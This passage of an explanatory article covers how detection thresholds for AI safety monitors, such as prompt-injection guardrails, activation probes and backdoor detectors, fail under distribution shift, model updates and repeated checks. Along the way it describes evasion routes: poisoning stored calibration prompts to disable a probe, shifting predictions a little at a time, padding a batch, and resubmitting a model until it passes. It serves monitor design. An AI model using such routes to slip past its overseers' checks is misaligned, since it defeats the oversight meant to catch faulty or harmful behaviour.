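Xiao put each threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, so that at most three of the 192 calibration replies could exceed it. None did for either model, which means the four highest scores were tied. The guardrail flagged 15 of Luna's 192 test replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). Since templates and formats changed together, the experiment can't show which change raised the scores.

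Luna's result could partly be bad luck with the templates. Each set had 24 templates with eight replies each, so 15 false alarms could come from only two templates. If each template counts as one example, up to 12% of new templates could plausibly cause false alarms even when none of the 24 did. Sol's 69 false alarms must have come from at least nine of the 24 templates, which is too many for bad luck to explain.

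The guardrail also missed nearly all the attacks, but the new templates didn't cause this. In 19 cases, Luna's reply carried the attacker's instructions in a form that the next two agents followed. The guardrail caught 11 of these at its default threshold and only 1 at the calibrated one, so calibration raised the missed-fault rate from 42% to 95%. But the default threshold also flagged 36% of Luna's legitimate test replies and 51% of Sol's. A reply that quotes an email on request overlaps with the email more than a reply that passes on an attack in new words. The AUROC for telling Luna's 19 harmful replies from its legitimate ones was only 0.64, so the guardrail would need a score that separates the two better even if the templates never changed.

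### The same prompts, scored by an updated model

A threshold can also fail when the candidates stay the same but the language model being monitored changes. Many monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. When the developer updates the model, its activations change, and so does the probe's score for every prompt.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how a fixed detection threshold performs after a language model is updated, using 16 public updates. For each update, they trained a probe on the old version to recognise harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They applied the same probe and threshold to the new version. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which made 18 cases in all.

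In the first nine cases, most updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. The false rejection rate at least doubled in eight of these cases. In the other nine, which mostly started from models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

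The table shows four of the cases. (Each ratio is an average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.)

| Update | False rejection rate, new ÷ old | Missed-fault rate, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17 | 60% → 21% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 58% → 43% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, one later training step | 1.05 | 17% → 16% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
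| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 26% → 64% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false rejection rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which users would soon notice. The change in the last row is more dangerous because the monitor raised fewer alarms while missing more than twice as many harmful prompts. AUROC barely changed in either case. Shire and Kim also applied an existing rule under which a probe is out of date if its AUROC drops by 0.05 or falls below 0.70, and the probe passed in all 18 cases.

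Most of the damage came from changes in the average and spread of the benign scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be their mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the values afterwards. Shire and Kim replaced each old score x with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and calculated how many of the replaced scores would exceed the threshold. They tried this for 63 combinations of update and layer. The predicted change in the false rejection rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true one in 57 of them, or in 46 if they allowed only the mean to change. Many of those were easy because the rate had hardly moved. For the 22 combinations where it had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the formula succeeded in 17, and the version with only a changed mean in 9. The shift in the running example is therefore a fair picture of what happens to a probe, but it leaves out the change in spread.

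How much fine-tuning shifts the scores depends on the training data. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false rejection rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target. After the same amount of training on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the highest rate at any layer was 1.6 times the target. A probe for harmful prompts may therefore need the closest checking after a safety update.

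### Noticing that a threshold has failed

When the screener starts rejecting a larger share of live candidates, either benign scores may have risen or more candidates may be faulty. In the running example, with 1% of candidates faulty and a threshold of 2.33, the screener normally rejects 1.4% of all candidates. A rise of 0.5 in benign scores increases this to 3.7%, but so does a rise in the share of faulty candidates from 1% to about 7.5%. Someone has to inspect the rejected candidates to find out which has happened.

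After a model update, a better option is to run stored benign prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim fitted a normal curve to the prompts' scores before and after the update, and raised an alarm if the estimated share of scores above the threshold had doubled or halved. They tested this check and three others on 156 combinations of update and layer.

| Check | Failed thresholds detected | Sound thresholds passed |
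|---|---|---|
| AUROC drop or low AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Normal curves fitted to benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Any difference between old and new benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the prompts above the threshold did about as well as fitting curves. A standard statistical test of whether two sets of scores differ raised many unnecessary alarms, because scores can change without many benign prompts crossing the threshold.

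All three checks on stored prompts would miss a change in the candidates themselves. If an email agent starts to receive new kinds of requests, the stored examples still score the same.

### Resetting the threshold

If an update has changed the scores, the screener can recalibrate on the new scores of the stored benign examples. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in their first nine cases. The average false rejection rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%.

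Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily return the missed-fault rate to its old value. For the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the rate was 60% before the update and 65% after the reset. For the same update on a second dataset, it rose from 29% to 37%. In the other seven cases, it ended up close to its old value or below it. The benign scores determine the new threshold, but the missed-fault rate depends on how well the updated model separates harmful prompts from benign ones.

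Harmful prompts among the stored examples raise the threshold, so an attacker who can add them can disable the monitor at the next reset. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of the 1,000 stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, the monitor missed at least 98% of harmful prompts after the threshold was reset.

A screener without trusted examples could use unlabelled traffic instead and keep the threshold at the same rank as before the update. This worked well if 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after. But if the harmful share rose to 5%, the new threshold was too high. The false rejection rate fell to 0.12%–0.31%, and the monitor missed 68%–80% of harmful prompts. The monitor would therefore fail during a wave of attacks.

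Resetting the threshold on old examples can't help if the candidates have changed, as in the tests by Karne and Xiao. The screener then has to collect new examples and make sure that they really are benign. This may be manageable for prompts but takes a lot of work for whole models, since each new way of training them needs its own set of clean models. Skipping this step can cause false rejections, as when MIST began to reject clean updates after an extra update for which nobody had recalibrated it.

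### Putting new scores on the old scale

Screeners can normalise the scores instead of moving the threshold. Khilar's rescaling did this, and it worked because the screener knew what had changed. A different learning rate mainly changes the size of the weight changes, so dividing by that size removes most of the difference. Rescaling wouldn't correct for training on another kind of data, which could also change which tokens the weights affect.

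When a probe's normalisation is remeasured for an updated model, the new examples must have the same mix of harmful and benign prompts as the original ones. The probes in Shire and Kim's study standardise each activation by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both measured on prompts that were half harmful. Remeasuring these values on the updated model with the same balanced prompts brought the false rejection rate to between 1.0% and 1.7%. With traffic that was only 1% harmful, the rate was between 4.7% and 24%, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine cases. A probe trained on balanced data has the average of harmful and benign prompts at the centre of its scale. If nearly all the new prompts are benign, standardising moves the benign ones to the centre, where they look much more harmful than before.

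Another repair translates the new model's activations back into those of the old model. This can leave the threshold just as unreliable even when AUROC is high. AUROC stayed high in every case, but with one of the two ways of fitting the translation, the false rejection rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, which included some further fine-tuned models.

#### A score that states its own false rejection rate

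Several teams may use the same detector with different thresholds. One might block whatever scores above a strict threshold, while another sends an alert at a looser one. If the detector's scores change with each release, every team has to find its threshold again.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) keeps a threshold usable across model releases by converting raw scores to a fixed scale. On this scale, 1% of benign candidates score above 0.3, 0.1% above 0.5 and 0.01% above 0.7. The developer fits a new conversion for each release using that release's benign scores, so a team that blocks everything above 0.5 keeps the same false rejection rate without changing its threshold.

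Berlin tested the conversion on a fraud detector for credit card payments, with 59,706 benign payments for calibration and 139,315 for testing.

| Score on the fixed scale | Target false rejection rate | Rate on test payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.05% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 1.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The last rate rests on only 13 payments, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. The calibration and test payments also came from a random split of one dataset, scored by a single detector, so they were exchangeable by design. The experiment shows that the conversion is accurate under good conditions, but it doesn't test whether the scale stays accurate over several releases.

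Keeping a whole scale accurate takes far more examples than keeping a single moderate threshold accurate. To estimate a false rejection rate p to within a relative error r, Berlin recommends about 4/(r²p) benign examples. For a rate of 0.1% and a relative error of at most 25%, that is 64,000 examples. Collecting that many is realistic for payments or prompts, but not for trained models.

Berlin assumes that attacks change quickly while benign candidates stay fairly stable. If so, benign examples collected at each release will also represent the benign candidates that arrive later. The difference between WildChat and LMSYS prompts suggests that a new group of users could break this assumption between releases. Even an accurate scale determines only how often good candidates are rejected, not how often faults are missed.

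### Reweighting the calibration examples

Sometimes the new candidates are of the same kinds as the calibration examples but in different proportions. The screener can then keep the old examples and weight them to match the new proportions.

Suppose a calibration set has 900 benign prompts in English and 100 in other languages. Five prompts from each group score above the threshold, so the false rejection rate is 1% overall, but about 0.6% for English and 5% for other languages. If half of the new prompts are in other languages, the rate rises to 2.8%. To correct for this, the screener gives each example a weight:

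w = (share of its kind among new benign candidates) / (share of its kind in the calibration set)

Here an English prompt has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a prompt in another language has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The ten prompts above the threshold have a total weight of 27.8 out of 1,000, which matches the rate of 2.8%. The screener raises the threshold until the total weight above it is low enough for the 1% target.

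For a guarantee like the rank rule's, the new candidate needs a weight as well. Its conformal p-value becomes

p = (w<sub>new</sub> + total weight of calibration examples that score at least as high) / (w<sub>new</sub> + total weight of all calibration examples)

If all the weights are equal, the weighted p-value is the ordinary conformal p-value. If the weights are correct, rejecting candidates whose p-value is at most α again keeps the average false rejection rate at or below α.

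Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative because a few examples get large weights. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's weight. Here it is 360 instead of 1,000.

Reweighting also requires that prompts of the same kind score alike in the old and new populations. It therefore can't repair a probe after a model update, when the same prompt gets a different score. The calibration set must also contain some examples of every kind. If a kind is very rare in the calibration set, w<sub>new</sub> may be so large that p can never fall to α, and the screener can't reject any candidate of that kind, however high its score.

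Reweighting the calibration set also requires the screener to know the new proportions of each kind of candidate. These usually come from unlabelled candidates, some of which may be faulty. Suppose attackers send many prompts that look like computer code. If the screener assumes those prompts are benign, it gives too much weight to harmless code in the calibration set. If harmless code tends to score high, the threshold rises and more attacks get through. Weighting by features that attackers don't influence much is safer, although attackers can also choose a prompt's language and length.

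### From easy examples to hard ones

In mechanistic anomaly detection, new candidates differ from the calibration examples almost by definition. People can confirm that a model is behaving normally only on cases they can check, but they want the detector to work on cases that are too hard for them to check.

Johnston and colleagues tested anomaly detection on examples that differed from the trusted ones. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when the name came from another group, such as Bob. The detector had to recognise when a model was using the faulty rule. Its trusted examples were normal answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, and the test used the hardest quarter, with names absent from the trusted examples.

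EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, describes related experiments with Mistral in a research update. The original task used only the names Alice and Bob. A simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on it, but could succeed just by identifying which name was in the prompt. When the task used more names, the best detector that used only trusted examples reached 0.87. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test examples reached 0.94, perhaps partly because it could learn what hard questions look like. For Llama, Johnston and colleagues report 0.79 with the same kind of access to test examples.

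The shift was sometimes much larger than intended. In a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. All the methods that EleutherAI tried on Mistral struggled with these questions. In questions about the populations of cities, the answers were just as unbalanced, but detection worked very well. There, faulty answers shifted the activations in a different direction than hard questions did.

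These results give only AUROC, not error rates at a particular threshold. This matters for the population questions because the detector's Mahalanobis distance adds up departures in every direction, including the harmless difference between easy and hard questions. With ten activations and a threshold that rejects 1% of normal answers to easy questions, a harmless shift by a Mahalanobis distance of 3 would raise the false rejection rate on hard questions to about 25%. AUROC could still be close to 1 if the faulty answers were further from the easy normal answers than the hard normal ones were.

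EleutherAI's data would allow a direct test, because they include easy normal examples that the detector wasn't trained on. A researcher could set a threshold that flags 1% of those examples, then count how many normal answers to hard questions exceed it.

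## What changes when many candidates, or many moments of one run, are screened?

A 1% false rejection rate applies to a single check, but a monitor for an AI agent may check every step of a task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a common rule that raises an alarm at the first step whose signal crosses a fixed threshold. At that rate, a benign run of 200 checks with independent scores has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>).

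Checks within a run are rarely independent, because neighbouring steps resemble each other. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that don't require independence. If each of n checks has a false alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is between p and np, capped at 100%. For 200 checks at 1%, it is between 1% and 100%, so the rate per check is a very poor predictor of how many benign runs the monitor will interrupt.

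### Limiting false alarms per run

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of checks. If a run has 200 checks and a limit of 1%, each check gets a limit of 0.005%. Under the rank rule, calibrating to that limit takes at least 19,999 benign checks.

The other remedy is to calibrate on the highest score of each benign run. A run causes an alarm when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the screener can treat the whole run as one candidate. Limiting false alarms to 1% of benign runs then requires 99 benign runs for calibration, or 299 for 95% confidence that the threshold from a particular calibration set meets the limit.

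The two remedies need about the same amount of data, since 99 runs of 200 checks contain 19,800 checks. With so little data, both set the threshold at the highest score observed. But the first remedy counts every check as a separate example, even though checks from the same run resemble each other, whereas the second assumes only that whole runs are exchangeable. If each step has its own threshold, the first remedy also needs far more runs (19,999), because each benign run then supplies only one example per step.

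With plenty of data, the Bonferroni correction is often too strict. In the running example, if all 200 checks of a run get the same score, a threshold of 2.33 is enough to limit false alarms to 1% of runs, but the correction still sets it at 3.89.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared the Bonferroni correction with highest-score calibration on an image generator that removes noise in 18 steps. The fault was a picture that nearly copied a training image. With a false-alarm limit of 5% per run and a threshold for each step, the Bonferroni correction needs at least 359 benign runs, while highest-score calibration needs 19. The researchers had 383. The Bonferroni correction produced false alarms in 1.7% to 2.1% of benign runs, depending on the anomaly score, and highest-score calibration produced them in 4.4% to 5.0%.

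Both versions missed less than 1% of the copies, which were easy to recognise because the researchers had left out pictures of intermediate similarity. Highest-score calibration mainly made the alarms come earlier. For one of the two scores, the average noise level at the decision was 7.7 instead of 4.9, which left more time to stop the copy.

#### What a limit per run costs in missed faults

A strict threshold is most likely to miss faults that are visible only briefly. In the running example with 200 independent checks, limiting false alarms to 1% of fault-free runs requires a threshold of 3.89. The monitor then misses 97% of faults that affect one check, 55% of those that affect 20 checks and 0.3% of those that affect all 200. A backdoor that makes an agent delete a file in one step is therefore much harder to catch than one that changes its behaviour throughout the task.

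Coarse scores make this worse, because a long benign run has many chances to reach the highest value. *PrefixGuard* (2026) monitored language model agents with a limit of 10% false alarms per run. Of 48 trained monitors, 25 never raised an alarm on the test runs, because benign calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that any threshold within the limit had to be set above it. On the benchmark where the monitors worked best, one version caught 84% of failures with false alarms in 9% of successful runs.

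A threshold can also vary over the run if benign scores normally rise at certain stages. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots. It measures how far each benign run departs from the average score at each step and calibrates on the largest departure, which again limits false alarms per run.

#### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

*TMT* (2026) uses highest-score calibration to detect backdoors in robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The first of its two anomaly scores measures how unusual the model's input representations are, and the second measures how unusually they change between layers. For the first score, the threshold is the 0.99 quantile of the highest scores in benign runs, plus their median absolute deviation as a margin. The detector raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

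The tests covered three attacks. BadVLA makes the robot fail its task, GoBA redirects it to the attacker's goal, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. A false rejection is a benign run with at least one alarm.

| Attack | False rejections, familiar tasks | Missed faults, familiar tasks | False rejections, new tasks | Missed faults, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 1.6% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
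| GoBA | 0.6% | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| DropVLA | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 26.4% |

The GoBA result on new tasks shows what usually happens when calibration runs no longer represent the candidates. Several older detectors did much worse there. STRIP, adapted for robots, had an AUROC of 0.94 but missed 96% of the GoBA runs at its calibrated threshold.

Gao found a similar problem with monitors that predict whether a language model agent will carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. Because a system may retry a task, Gao treated ten attempts at the same case as one unit and calibrated the thresholds on the highest score among the safe attempts in each of 100 cases. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of new cases. For the monitor at 18.7%, Gao calculates that a result at least that bad would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time.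 At a 5% limit, no monitor caught more than 2 of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

### When one rejection causes the next

Some monitors compare new observations with those they accepted earlier, so one false rejection can lead to others. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes such a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. A model predicts a machine's remaining life from a window of sensor data, and an attacker may tamper with the data to make a failing machine look healthy, or the reverse. Remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The anomaly score therefore mainly measures how far a new prediction is from the last few accepted ones, projected forward to the present.

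When the monitor rejects a window, it passes the decision to a human and leaves the prediction out of its history, so the history excludes detected attacks. But if the prediction has changed for a legitimate reason, the monitor compares the next windows with an outdated history and may reject them too.

Calibration on separate windows doesn't account for these chains, because it calculates each score as if the monitor had accepted every earlier window. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 simulated jet engines, with a target of rejecting 5% of clean windows.

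| Accepted predictions in the history | Clean windows rejected, calibrated per window | Clean windows rejected, calibrated on whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

To calibrate on whole trajectories, the researchers ran the actual monitor on each calibration engine from start to finish. They multiplied the per-window thresholds by a factor and chose the smallest factor for which

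(sum of the engines' shares of rejected windows + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 5%

m is the number of calibration engines, and the "+1" in the numerator allows for a new engine on which the monitor rejects everything. Raising the threshold can occasionally cause more rejections, because accepting one more window changes the history. The researchers therefore used, for each factor, the worst share at that factor or any larger one. With five predictions in the history, they had to raise the thresholds by 40% to 44%.

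As with the rank rule, a 5% target requires at least 19 calibration engines and a 1% target requires at least 99. Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated on 50 at a time, so their monitor never rejected anything at a 1% target.

This guarantee limits the average share of a machine's windows that the monitor rejects, not the chance that a machine has at least one false alarm. In this test, a rate of 3.4% still amounts to three or four rejected windows per engine. An operator who must stop the machine at the first alarm needs a threshold calibrated on each machine's highest score instead. Chains of rejections don't affect that calibration, because the monitor has accepted every window before the first alarm.

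The higher thresholds also let more attacks through. In simulations of machines observed until they failed, whole-trajectory calibration reduced the average share of clean windows rejected from 9.8% to 3.3%. But the share of healthy windows in which an attacker could fake an urgent fault without detection rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

An attacker can do much better by changing the predictions a little at a time, because the threshold limits the size of each change but not the total. The monitor accepts each small change and adds it to the history, which makes the next one look normal. On the jet engines, an idealised attacker of this kind succeeded in 64% of healthy windows, even with 30 predictions in the history.

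### Limiting wrong rejections in a batch

In a batch of separate candidates, such as the models in a library, one false rejection doesn't invalidate the other decisions. A reviewer may care more about the share of rejections that are wrong, which also depends on the base rate. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share, with the share counted as zero when the screener rejects nothing.

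The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits this rate to a chosen value q in a batch of m candidates.

1. The screener computes a conformal p-value for each candidate and sorts the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. The screener finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most kq/m.
3. The screener rejects the k candidates with the lowest p-values.

Roughly, the procedure works because the chance that a benign candidate has a p-value of kq/m or less is at most kq/m. Among m candidates, that gives at most about kq false rejections, or a fraction q of the k rejections.

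All the p-values come from the same calibration set, so if its examples happen to score low, every new candidate looks more anomalous. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below q, averaged over calibration sets.

Other methods fail under this dependence. Fisher's combination test, for example, adds up the logarithms of the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any fault. Bates and colleagues show that the test's false alarm rate rises from an intended 5% to 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large.

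#### How many examples a batch needs

With n calibration examples, no p-value can be below 1/(n+1), so rejecting k of m candidates together at a false discovery rate of q requires n ≥ m/(qk) − 1. The table applies this formula with m = 1,000 and q = 10%.

| Calibration examples | Lowest possible p-value | Fewest candidates the screener can reject |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 100 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 10 |
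| 9,999 | 0.01% | 1 |

With 999 calibration examples, the screener can't reject one extreme candidate on its own, but it can reject ten together if they all score above every calibration example. About one benign candidate in the batch would score that high by chance, which is a tenth of the ten rejections.

The method can require far more calibration examples than are available. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (2026) applies the formula to gene editing, where selecting one of 2,000 candidates at a 10% limit requires 19,999 calibration examples and a public dataset has only ten. In the earlier example of a 100,000-model library, a scanner might detect 88 backdoored models. Limiting wrong rejections to 10% by this method would require over 11,000 clean models.

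Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, show that about m/(qk) examples are also enough when k faults are clearly detectable. With that many, the procedure catches nearly as many faults as it would if the screener knew the exact distribution of benign scores. If half the candidates are clearly faulty, as few as five or ten examples can be enough, however large the batch.

Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values to be valid for at least 90% of calibration sets, instead of only on average. One version of this adjustment raises the lowest possible p-value to about 4.6/n, so rejecting ten of 1,000 candidates together requires about 4,600 calibration examples instead of 999.

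The procedure can miss nearly all faults when they are rare. In the running example, a single rejection among 1,000 candidates requires a score above 3.72, which only 4% of faulty candidates reach. If 10% of candidates are faulty and the calibration set is very large, the larger number of faults allows the threshold to fall to about 2.85, but the screener still misses about 80% of them.

An attacker can influence the threshold because it depends on the whole batch. In a batch of 1,000, a faulty candidate with a p-value of 0.0001 is just anomalous enough for the screener to reject it and no others. If the attacker adds 1,000 ordinary-looking candidates, the limit for a single rejection falls to 0.00005 and the faulty candidate passes.

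### Submitting a model until it passes

A developer whose model fails a screen may change something and submit it again. If the screen misses a fault 30% of the time and the tries are independent, a faulty model passes at least one of five tries with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. With ten tries, this rises to 97%. An honest developer can produce the same effect by training five versions and releasing whichever one passes.

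How much retries help a faulty model pass depends on what changes between them. If the screen has no random element, an unchanged model gets the same score every time. Retries also make no difference if 30% of faults always pass and the other 70% never do. Retraining with a new random seed, or screening with new test inputs, can bring the chance of passing within five tries closer to the 83% expected if the tries were independent. A developer who learns from each rejection how to lower the score may do better still. By the same reasoning as Gao's limits for repeated checks, the chance of passing within five tries can be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

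The screener can allow for retries by treating all permitted tries as one candidate and setting the threshold using the lowest score among them. In the running example, a threshold of 1.48 misses 30% of faults on a single try and rejects 7% of good candidates. To keep the missed-fault rate at 30% over five independent tries, the threshold must fall to 0.52. Each try then rejects 30% of good candidates, but only 0.3% of good candidates are rejected on all five.

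Retries can improve a screen if its threshold accounts for them, because five independent scores contain more information than one. Averaging the five scores works better than using the lowest. At the same missed-fault rate of 30%, averaging would wrongly reject only about 0.004% of good candidates. The gain would be smaller for a real model, because its repeated scores share many of the same errors.

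A fixed threshold above the lowest possible score can't make up for unlimited independent tries, because each try adds another chance to pass. The screener therefore needs to cap the number of tries and record earlier rejections. The cap also has to apply to slightly altered models and submissions under another name, or the developer can start again.
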